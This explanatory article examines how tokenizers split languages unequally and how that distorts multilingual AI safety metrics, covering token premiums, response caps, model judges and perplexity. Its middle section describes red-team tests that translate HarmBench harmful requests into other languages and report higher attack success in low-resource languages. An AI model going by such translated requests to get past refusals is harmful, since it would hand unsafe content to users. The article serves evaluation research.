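# Tokenizer Disparities and the Comparability of AI Safety Metrics Across Languages

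## Tokens, languages and how safety is scored

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a single byte from the model's fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model reads it. It splits some languages far more finely than others, so a sentence in Amharic can need several times as many tokens as its English translation. Companies and government institutes increasingly test the safety of models in many languages. Some of these tests average a quantity over tokens, and others stop the model's response after a set number of tokens. It is therefore unclear whether safety scores in English and Hindi are comparable.

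### How text becomes tokens

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to split words. Their algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and counts again. In a toy text where "the" occurs six times and "this" three times, the pair t+h occurs nine times, so it merges first. The most frequent pair is then th+e, with six occurrences, and after that merge "the" is one symbol while "this" is still three (th, i, s). Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the developer sets its size by deciding when to stop. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order they were learned, as the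 survey *Between words and characters* (2021) explains.

Frequent words become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces, but which words are frequent depends on the training text. If most of that text is English, English gets most of the merges. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, treat this as a basic limit of frequency-based methods, which capture low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) poorly. Users can't change the vocabulary, which is fixed at training, and Somide (2026) points out in *The African Language Tax* that it affects every later request.

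Characters are an awkward starting point for a multilingual tokenizer because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has more than 130,000 of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 started from bytes instead, and most developers have since followed. A byte has only 256 possible values, and UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, writes each character as one to four bytes. A byte-level tokenizer can therefore represent any text. Where no merge applies, it leaves the separate bytes as tokens, which is called byte fallback.

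Fallback produces more tokens per character in some scripts than in others. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte in UTF-8, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, three. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call this number the "encoding floor", meaning a character's length before any merges. The name is a little misleading, since merges can push the real count well below it. Merges often do little to shorten Amharic, though. Its script, Ethiopic, also takes three bytes per character, and *EXECUTE* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand their own tokens, reports that the tokenizers it covers split most Amharic characters into three tokens each. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that 45% to 89% of Amharic tokens are single fallback bytes, depending on which of three tokenizers is used. Single-byte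 tokens are also common in English, at 18% of web text with one of those tokenizers, but there they are mostly digits, punctuation marks and line breaks.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for one greeting in 20 languages, using the company's older and newer tokenizers. The greeting begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" in English and "नमस्ते, मेरा नाम जीपीटी-4o है" in Hindi. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) names the tokenizers as cl100k for GPT-4 and o200k for GPT-4o.

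| The whole greeting | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 82 | 87 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 82 | 219 |
| Tokens with cl100k | 27 | 90 |
| Tokens with o200k | 24 | 31 |

The English text comes to 24 tokens if each word is one token and the punctuation marks and the parts of "GPT-4o" are separate tokens (Hello / , / my / name / is / GPT / - / 4 / o / . and so on). The Hindi greeting begins with the letter न, which UTF-8 stores as three bytes, E0, A4 and A8. Without merges, the Hindi would need 219 tokens, one per byte. For the same text and encoding, the older tokenizer's merges reduce this to about one token per character, and the newer tokenizer, whose vocabulary is roughly twice as large, uses fewer than two tokens per word.

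Full byte fallback occurs when a tokenizer's vocabulary leaves out a script. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found that Mistral's Tekken tokenizer has no tokens for the script of Odia, an Indian language. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens: three for each of the 31 Odia characters, and one each for the five spaces and the closing mark. Shravan's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of the same size, splits the sentence into 21.

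### Token probabilities and refusal training

At each step a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To write a response, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a limit. The same probabilities can also score a text that already exists. For a text $t$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the formula in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) amounts to

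$$P(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{NLL}(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a whole text is under the model. If a tokenizer splits a word into three tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the word's probability is their product, one eighth. The tokenizer determines the number of tokens, $L$, so any score that divides by $L$ also depends on the tokenizer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes this about the usual per-token measures.

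After its initial training, a model only continues text, even when the text is a harmful request. Developers then train it further to refuse. In one common method, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a response that declines, and adjust the model until declining is the more probable continuation. The examples in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) consist of a refusal statement followed by a rationale. One experiment there replaced the stock statement with 15 hand-written variants and kept the rationales. The resulting models wrongly refused fewer requests that only looked harmful, though still more than models trained on the rationales alone. The wording of the examples therefore affects what the model learns, and the model receives that wording as tokens. Other methods reward preferred responses instead of supplying them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes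 the result as a model that identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out.

Safety training carries over imperfectly from English to other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds safety data for 60 languages from a small set of English prompts, reports that people who write in low-resource languages are the least protected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise cites emerging evidence in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and mixed-language prompts.

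None of this yet shows that the tokenizer is responsible. A model may fail to refuse in Amharic because it saw few Amharic refusals, because it knows little Amharic, or because the tokenizer splits Amharic into single bytes. A shortage of text tends to produce all three, but they don't always occur together. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time split low-resource languages in Latin script less finely than some better-resourced languages in other scripts. Resource level and splitting are therefore separate variables, and a study that records only one of them cannot show which is causing the failures.

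### A safety test from start to finish

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small test that has all the usual stages and ran on a laptop in about two hours. It began with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection published by Mazeika and colleagues. Half were self-contained, a quarter came with a background passage that the request refers to, and a quarter asked for copyrighted text. Token counts can matter even at this stage, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and a long passage uses more of them in a language that the tokenizer splits more finely. The window is rarely a constraint for requests of a sentence or two.

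Gaikwad then machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger exercise in which government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, using a mix of human and machine translation, with native speakers checking the results. Translation changes the token count and sometimes, unintentionally, the content. A request that loses its original meaning may draw a harmless response for reasons unrelated to tokens. As a partial check, Gaikwad kept only requests on which two translation systems broadly agreed, and the rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

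Testers then normally cap the model's response at a set number of tokens. The tokenizer affects the result most directly at this step, because the same number of tokens holds more content in some languages than in others. HarmBench sets the cap at 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues chose a single value after finding that earlier papers had used different ones, and that the choice could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% with the simple phrase-matching judges those papers used. Vij and colleagues tuned their token limits in advance, along with other settings. Gaikwad's note does not state a cap, so readers cannot tell how much of a Bengali or Yoruba response may have been cut off.

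A judge labels each response. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or, most often now, another language model. Gaikwad used Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model that Meta trained to sort responses into safe and unsafe. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) had a larger model assess separately whether the assistant refused and whether the response was harmful. This allows for deflections, responses that neither refuse nor fulfil the request, often because the model did not understand it. A model judge has its own tokenizer, so it also receives a finely split response in fragments. The harm this does is difficult to separate from the judge's general weakness in the language. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the automated labels in the institutes' exercise differed from the human ones in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Vij and colleagues used the human label wherever the two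 disagreed.

The last step is to calculate the rate, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the response as a success for the attacker. A 20-token response counts as much as a 500-token one, so tokens can affect the rate only through the earlier stages. Excluding copyright requests, Gaikwad recorded no unsafe responses to 75 English requests and 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translated ones. A significance test found a probability of about 1 in 770 that a gap this large would arise by chance, but it treated the 375 requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests translated five times. Gaikwad presents the result as an existence proof, which seems right. The highest Yoruba figure, 24% for requests with a background passage, rests on six responses that a small model labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

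Some other safety scores compare the probabilities that a model assigns to prepared texts, without using a response or a judge. The token count is then part of the calculation.

### Measurement effects and behaviour effects

A model's safety scores can differ between Hindi and English because of a measurement effect or a behaviour effect. In a measurement effect, the score changes though the behaviour does not. For example, a token cap may cut off the Hindi response during its introduction, before any harmful detail, so the judge passes it. The English response to the same request reaches the detail and fails, even though the model was equally willing to comply in both languages. In a behaviour effect, the model acts less safely in one language, for instance by refusing the request in English but carrying it out in Hindi. Correcting a measurement effect requires a better test, while correcting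 a behaviour effect requires a safer model.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) supplies the theory behind this distinction. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions, by an ideal standard of success that the judge only approximates. Two rates can be used to compare safety only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own probability. The paper lists the maximum number of tokens among the settings that govern a model's response, along with others such as the system prompt. A 512-token limit is not the same condition in every language, because it allows more text in some languages than in others.

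Some cases do not fit cleanly into either of the two categories. Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests because the model reproduced English song lyrics on demand but was not fluent enough in Yoruba to write them. The model's behaviour did differ between the languages, and a raw score would make it look safer in Yoruba, but the difference came from its lack of fluency.

The two effects can also cancel. Without a cap, a model might carry out 20 of 100 harmful requests in Amharic and 10 of the same 100 in English. If the cap cuts off 10 of those 20 Amharic responses before they reach anything harmful, the measured rate is 10% in both languages.

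## How many more tokens some languages need, and why

A token cap or a per-token average distorts a comparison between two languages only to the extent that the tokenizer splits them differently. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needs 57% more tokens than English for the same sentences, and Santali, another language of India, needs nearly fourteen times as many as English. Researchers measure this gap in several ways, and the choice of measure or test text can change its measured size considerably.

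### Four measures and where they fail

The most direct measure is the token premium. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, defined it as the ratio of token counts for a text and its translation:

$$P_A = \frac{N_A}{N_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of tokens a tokenizer needs for a text in language A, and $N_{\text{en}}$ is the number it needs for the English version. At a premium of 2, a fixed token limit holds half as much content as in English. The Hindi greeting in the earlier table has a premium of 31/24, or 1.29, with OpenAI's newer tokenizer, o200k, but one greeting is a small sample. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found a premium of 1.57 for Hindi with the same tokenizer on the 2,009 sentences of FLORES-200, a collection that professional translators put into about 200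 languages. Most of the studies below use FLORES-200.

There are two ways to calculate a token ratio over many sentences. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, averaged the ratios of individual sentences, while Arimbur and colleagues divided the total token count for one language by the total for the other. Somide prefers totals because the ratios for short sentences are unstable. For Hindi with o200k, the two methods give 1.59 and 1.57, so the choice matters little in that case.

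A language's premium is its token count divided by the English count, so it can look low simply because the tokenizer handles English badly. Sarvam-1, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but Arimbur and colleagues found that its tokenizer also needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does. The Marathi premium rises to 1.25 when GPT-4o's English count is used instead.

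The corpus token count, which is the total $N_A$ for a fixed parallel text, avoids this problem because it has no denominator. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare tokenizers across 97 languages. However, the count is meaningful only for the text it was computed on, and dividing it by the English count turns it back into a premium.

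Both measures fail on tokenizers that discard text. Some older tokenizers have no byte fallback, so they replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. A whole run of foreign characters can collapse into one token, which makes the tokenizer look very efficient. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese with T5, a Google model from 2019, probably because T5 loses most of the Chinese text. They suggest instead that its vocabulary must include many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown shows only ten characters that take three bytes in UTF-8, as nearly all common Chinese characters do. To avoid this problem, Petrov and colleagues excluded any language in which a tokenizer marks more than 10% of the characters as unknown. For Flan-T5, a later version of T5, that rule removed 42% of the languages, including Chinese. Byte-level tokenizers never produce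 unknown tokens.

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

$$F_A = \frac{N_A}{W_A}$$

where $W_A$ is the number of words. It is useful for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but it travels badly. Chinese, Japanese and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so the count depends on whichever program divides the text. Even where spaces exist, words carry different amounts of content. Arnett and colleagues cite a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer splits that word into six tokens and gives each of the six English words one token, the fertilities are six and one, although both sentences need the same number of tokens.

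Some published premiums are really ratios of fertilities. Somide's are of this kind, and they relate to the token premium as follows:

$$\frac{F_A}{F_{\text{en}}} = P_A \times \frac{W_{\text{en}}}{W_A}$$

Somide interprets the result as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, which is correct only if both languages use the same number of words. For Amharic with o200k, Somide's figure is 7.4, while Churchill and Skiena's token premium, on largely the same sentences, is 5.9. The two figures would differ by this much if the Amharic translations contained about a fifth fewer words than the English originals.

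The fourth measure leaves the tokenizer out altogether. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium as the ratio of UTF-8 bytes for parallel text, and they break it into three factors:

$$BP_A = \frac{B_A}{B_{\text{en}}} = \frac{B_A}{C_A} \times \frac{C_A}{C_{\text{en}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{en}}}{B_{\text{en}}}$$

where $B$ counts bytes and $C$ counts characters. The first factor depends mostly on the script, and the second on how many characters the language needs for the same content. The third is close to 1 for plain English text. For the Hindi greeting the product is 2.52 × 1.06 × 1, or 2.67. In Chinese the first two factors roughly cancel, because each character takes three bytes but the text needs far fewer characters. Petrov and colleagues measured a Chinese byte premium of 0.93.

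Developers often report the size of training data in bytes. Comparing languages by these raw sizes is a common error, which byte premiums correct. Georgian has a byte premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian text holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. A study that ranks languages by bytes of training text will therefore overstate the resources of languages like Georgian.

The byte premium can stand in for the token premium only for models that read single bytes, where the two are identical. For those models, Petrov and colleagues found premiums from 0.87 for Yue Chinese to 3.94 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, so languages still need different numbers of tokens without merges. For other models, merges can push the token premium above or below the byte premium. The Hindi greeting has 2.67 times the bytes of the English one, but its token premium is 3.33 with the older OpenAI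 tokenizer, cl100k, and 1.29 with o200k.

### The first large measurements

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200. With cl100k, Portuguese needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as English for the same text, Standard Arabic 3.0 times, Burmese 11.7 times and Shan 15.1 times. With the older GPT-2 tokenizer, Shan needed 18.8 times as many. Unicode stores one Shan word for "you" as four characters, a consonant and three marks. The word becomes nine tokens in cl100k, while the English word is one token.

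The five multilingual tokenizers among the 17 had more even premiums across languages. XLM-R's premium for Bulgarian, for example, was 1.16, compared with 5.51 for GPT-2's tokenizer. Still, each of the five had a premium above 2.5 for at least one language. Tokenizers built for French, German and Vietnamese used fewer tokens for English than for any other foreign language, even close relatives such as Dutch for the German tokenizer. Petrov and colleagues suspect that this is because web pages in every language contain a lot of English.

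Ahia and colleagues published similar results in the same year. They found that languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. They were studying prices, since companies charge by the token, but one of their experiments is directly relevant to testing. They gave ChatGPT news articles to summarise, preceded by worked examples. The model could take in only 4,096 tokens at the time, and for most of the Telugu and Amharic articles not even one example fitted. The English test could include examples that did not fit in the Telugu one, so the two scores came from different conditions.

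### What newer tokenizers have changed

Tokenizer vocabularies have become much larger since 2023, and several audits from 2026 show who has benefited. Arimbur and colleagues measured nine public tokenizers on 25 Indian language-script combinations. The table gives the token premium for six of them.

| Language (script) | GPT-4 (cl100k) | GPT-4o (o200k) | Mistral-Nemo (Tekken) | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
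| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 8.32 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 1.46 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 12.93 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 12.45 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's change of tokenizer cut the premium for Hindi, Bengali and Telugu by a factor of three to four. The premium fell less for Odia, hardly changed for Mizo and rose slightly for Santali. Because the two tokenizers need almost the same number of tokens for English, the rise for Santali reflects an actual increase in tokens, with o200k using about 6% more than its predecessor. The last column shows that the premium for Santali depends on the tokenizer. Sarvam AI built its tokenizer for Indian languages, and its premium is at most 2.5 for all 25 combinations.

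The pattern is similar outside India. Churchill and Skiena's figures fell from 10.0 to 1.8 for Armenian and from 2.5 to 1.5 for Vietnamese with the move from cl100k to o200k. Shan fell from 15.3 to 8.1, which is still very high. Progress has also been slow for many African languages. For those Somide measured, the average ratio of fertilities is 3.31 with cl100k and 2.38 with Gemma 4, the best of the eleven tokenizers in the main comparison. N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related West African languages, reaches 8.9 with GPT-5, which still uses o200k.

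Well-resourced languages can also need more tokens than English. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens for professional translations of English news with seven current tokenizers. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English, while Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. For the six tokenizers that Serval ran on all 124 translations, the median ratio to English was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The regional and overseas languages of France, such as Breton and Tahitian, had ratios between 1.6 and 3.3, but these come from a single short text.

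In the same data, the premium depends strongly on the model. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, has a premium of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 with Mistral's Tekken. English token counts vary too. Anthropic's current Claude tokenizer needs 84,000 tokens for the English news texts, whereas the others need 52,000 to 54,000. Its French premium is still an ordinary 1.45 because it splits both French and English more finely. A limit of 512 tokens therefore allows Claude a noticeably shorter English response than it allows the other models.

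Latin script doesn't guarantee a low premium either. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short items of Python tutoring into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest premium, 2.37, against 1.56 for Bengali. The researchers attribute Yoruba's high premium to its tone marks and the dots under some of its letters, which cause the tokenizer to split words it would otherwise handle normally. The Yoruba text was machine-translated, so the exact figure is uncertain. The Bengali items keep programming terms in English, as Bengali teachers do. The premium was higher in items with little English, rising from 1.65 to 2.11 among the short phrases. Safety tests on prompts that mix English with another language will likewise show smaller token gaps than tests on prompts entirely in the other language.

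*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) covers 31 languages with seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The premium for Amharic falls from 10.0 with older tokenizers to 6.8 with o200k, and for Yoruba from 5.5 to 3.1. These figures roughly agree with the other audits, but the Vietnamese premium of 3.6 with o200k is more than twice the 1.5 that Churchill and Skiena found on FLORES-200 with the same tokenizer.

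The way the file stores its accents may be responsible. Unicode can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accents. The second form usually takes more tokens, and Vietnamese uses accents heavily. Serval and Somide converted their texts to the single-character form before counting. Câmara describes the source files as normalized without saying to which form. If this is the cause, one copy of a Vietnamese prompt could take twice as many tokens as another that looks identical on screen.

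The Declaration is also a weak basis for such measurements in general, because it is short and written in legal language. When Arnett and colleagues computed byte premiums from several collections, the values from FLORES-200 and the Bible correlated at 0.94, but those from the Declaration correlated at only 0.74 with FLORES-200 and 0.18 with the Bible. They left the Declaration out of their later analysis. Câmara acknowledges that a check on FLORES-200 is needed.

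Câmara's conclusion that Tucano needs fewer tokens for Guarani than six other tokenizers do seems to depend on how many tokens each one needs for English. Tucano, a Brazilian model whose tokenizer has a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has a Guarani premium of 1.61, and the lowest premium among the other six is 2.11. Each premium is a tokenizer's Guarani count divided by its own English count. If Tucano needs 31% more tokens for English than its closest rival, which is plausible for a Portuguese vocabulary, the two need the same number of tokens for Guarani. Determining which needs fewer requires the raw counts.

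### Why equal training data leaves a gap

A language's share of the training text clearly affects its premium. Serval trained a series of French–English tokenizers on European Parliament debates, changing only the share of French. The French premium was about 1.8 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with a quarter French. Raising the share to three quarters reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. Odia and Bengali provide further evidence. Both scripts take three bytes per character, yet o200k gives Odia almost three times the premium of Bengali, so most of the difference must come from the number of merges each language received.

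Unequal training data is not the whole explanation. In a 2025 study, Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one language, so languages did not share a vocabulary. Every language had 300 megabytes of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes, but token counts on FLORES-200 still differed widely. Because 300 megabytes holds less content in a language with a high byte premium, the team also trained tokenizers on amounts of text adjusted for this. The adjustment had no detectable effect.

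The researchers then looked for features of the languages and texts that predict the counts. The best single predictor was the overlap between the tokens in the training text and those in the test text, which accounted for 24% of the variation between languages. The average length of the tokens accounted for 17% and the proportion of spaces for 16%. Together the three accounted for only 30%, partly because they explain some of the same variation. These correlations don't show that changing a feature would change the count, so the researchers next altered the conditions one at a time.

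**Training text.** Web text varies in quality, and a tokenizer trained on poor or unrelated text may learn the wrong merges. To test this, Arnett and colleagues took seven languages with very high token counts, among them Khmer, Burmese and Maltese, and retrained their tokenizers on text parallel to English. The counts fell by about 1% on average, mostly at the smallest vocabulary size. This test isn't decisive on its own, because the new training text did not overlap significantly more with the test text than the old training text had. An earlier experiment by Ahia and colleagues avoids this problem, because they trained tokenizers on parallel text in many scripts and counted tokens on the same text. The counts were still uneven at every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000.

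Most tokenizers split text at spaces and never merge across them, so each word needs at least one token, however large the vocabulary. A language that uses more words to express the same content therefore has a higher minimum token count. Arnett and colleagues removed this restriction with SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding in which a token may span several words. The average token count and the spread between languages both fell at every vocabulary size they tried. The proportion of spaces still predicted token counts at all but one of those sizes, so SuperBPE reduced the effect of spaces but did not eliminate it.

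**Vocabulary size.** A larger vocabulary lowers the token count in every language, but the spread in token counts between languages was not significantly smaller at the largest vocabulary size than at the smallest. Giving each language a different vocabulary size did reduce the spread. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size for each language, used it to estimate the size needed to reach a common target count, and trained a new tokenizer at that size. The variance between languages fell to about 15% of its value with equal vocabulary sizes.

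**Script.** After both of these changes, the number of bytes per character and the number of characters a language needs for the same content still predicted the token counts. These two factors make up the byte premium. Differences in bytes per character come from UTF-8, and a different encoding could remove them. The number of characters depends on the language and its spelling.

Comparing the same text in two scripts helps separate the effect of the script from that of the language. Arimbur and colleagues used Wikipedia passages in twelve South Asian languages that native speakers had also written out in Latin letters. With cl100k, the Latin version needed 25% to 53% as many tokens as the original. With o200k, the two versions were within about 10% of each other for most of the languages, and with Sarvam-30B, the Latin version usually needed more tokens. The penalty for a script therefore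 depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters, so a safety test in Devanagari may involve quite different token counts from those of real users' text.

### Remedies

The experiments with single-language tokenizers suggest two remedies: a vocabulary size suited to each language, and merges across spaces. Neither transfers directly to a large model, which has one vocabulary for all its languages. More entries for Khmer mean fewer for some other language, or a bigger vocabulary overall. Serval's prototype illustrates this tradeoff. Its vocabulary is the same size as that of Mistral's Tekken but is mainly devoted to French and English. It needs 13% fewer tokens than Tekken for French news, but 30% to 38% more for Spanish and German. Whether merging across spaces makes a model worse is unknown, because Arnett and colleagues trained no language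 models with their tokenizers. They raise the possibility that very long tokens leave a model with too little computation for each piece of text.

A third method, from *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025), builds a shared vocabulary with the usual algorithm but chooses each merge differently. Before each merge, the program checks a small parallel text to see which language currently needs the most tokens. It then counts pairs in that language's training text alone, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary, and applies the merge to all languages. The training text need not be parallel, and the finished tokenizer splits new text in the usual way.

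With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this reduced inequality between languages from 0.064 to 0.007 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every language needs the same number of tokens. Overall compression did not get worse. When the program had no parallel text and used preset targets for each language, the index fell only to 0.040.

To check whether their tokenizer made models worse, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters and ran twelve multilingual benchmarks. Compared with ordinary byte-pair encoding, scores rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, and nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence that the method does no harm, because the models were small and many scores were close to guessing. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95%, about the 25% expected from chance, so a worse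 tokenizer could hardly have lowered the score. The test also used a compromise version of the method, which chooses half of the merges in the usual way and has a Gini index of 0.015. Still, the result shows that a far more even vocabulary is possible without an obvious loss of quality.

All three remedies require training a model from scratch or retraining much of it. Churchill and Skiena tried to improve a finished model instead. They gave a single token to each of a set of characters that the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, splits into several. The model had never seen these new tokens, so they estimated each one's internal representation from those of the pieces it replaces. In 12 low-resource languages, the model's internal state at the end of a sentence was often similar before and after the change. This doesn't show that its responses stay the same, let alone its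 refusals. Adding tokens may also reduce token counts only modestly in languages whose letters already have single tokens. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

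## Scores built on token probabilities

Some safety scores use the probabilities a model assigns to existing text. Researchers may compare the probability of a refusal with that of a harmful answer, and companies may block prompts whose probability is suspiciously low. These scores usually average over tokens, so a language's token premium directly affects them. The size of the distortion depends on the formula and on how well the model has learned the language.

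### What each formula divides by

The common measures all start from the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which adds up minus the log of each token's probability. One measure is this total itself. The others divide it by the text's length in tokens ($N$), bytes ($B$) or characters ($C$):

$$\text{per-token NLL} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{N}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{N}\right)$$

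$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{B \ln 2}, \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{C \ln 2}$$

The logarithm is natural, so dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Researchers call the undivided total the sentence NLL, even when the text is longer than a sentence. For all five measures, a lower value means the model predicted the text better.

Suppose a model gives the English and Hindi greetings from the earlier table the same total score, 100. The score is invented, but the token counts are real and come from OpenAI's older tokenizer, cl100k.

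| Measure | Divisor (English, Hindi) | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence NLL | none | 100 | 100 |
| Per-token NLL | tokens (27, 90) | 3.70 | 1.11 |
| Perplexity | tokens (27, 90) | 41 | 3.0 |
| Bits per byte | bytes (82, 219) | 1.76 | 0.66 |
| Bits per character | characters (82, 87) | 1.76 | 1.66 |

The example assumes that the model predicts the two greetings equally well, yet the Hindi perplexity is less than a tenth of the English one. With the newer tokenizer, o200k, the perplexities would be 65 and 25, so a lower premium reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Bits per byte also makes Hindi look easier, because Devanagari takes three bytes per character.

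Splitting text into more tokens can leave its total negative log-probability unchanged, because many of the extra tokens are easy to predict. In UTF-8, a Devanagari character begins with the byte E0, followed by A4 or A5. A model trained on plenty of Hindi gives the correct first two bytes probabilities close to 1, so nearly all of a letter's negative log-probability comes from the third byte. If the letter's total is 3, the average per token is 3 when the letter is a single token and 1 when it is split into three.

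For language A and English, the relationship is

$$\frac{\text{per-token NLL}_A}{\text{per-token NLL}_{\text{en}}} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}_A / \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{en}}}{P_A}$$

where $P_A$ is the token premium. A language therefore looks easier than English by perplexity whenever its premium is larger than the ratio of the two totals. A model can be twice as bad at predicting a language and still get a lower perplexity on it, if the tokenizer splits that language into three times as many tokens.

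### How closely rankings follow the token count

*Apples to Apples?* tests how much this matters in trained models. The researchers used 50 small models with the GPT-2 architecture, each trained on about 20 million words of a single language. There were five models for each of ten languages, with vocabularies from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The training text was parallel across languages, so every model had seen the same content. They scored all 50 on FLORES-200 and compared each measure's ranking with the ranking by the length it divides by, using a rank correlation, where −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

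| Measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Per-token NLL | tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence NLL | tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence NLL | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence NLL | characters | −0.38 |

The first four correlations are statistically significant and the three for sentence NLL are not. Six larger models, trained on about 400 million words each of Chinese, English or Arabic, showed the same pattern.

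The figure of −0.93 is weaker evidence about languages than it appears, because it pools models with different vocabulary sizes. A smaller vocabulary produces more tokens and lower perplexity within every language, which accounts for much of the ranking. The correlation between sentence NLL and characters is based on only ten languages, so even a moderate relationship could fail to reach significance.

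The effect of language is easier to see when several languages share one tokenizer. The researchers ran OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, on FLORES-200 in four languages. They also took its results on tests of whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. The token counts below are estimated by dividing the sentence NLL by the per-token NLL.

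| GPT-2 | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.8 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Sentence NLL | 99 | 278 | 249 | 251 |
| Tokens per sentence | 25 | 80 | 110 | 100 |
| Grammar test | 97% | 54% | 43% | 50% |

GPT-2 is best at Russian and worst at English by perplexity, although its Russian grammar score is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its total negative log-likelihood (NLL) for a Russian sentence is 2.5 times that for the English one, but the tokenizer splits Russian into more than four times as many tokens, so the average per token, which determines perplexity, is lower. English ranks first by a wide margin on total NLL per sentence.

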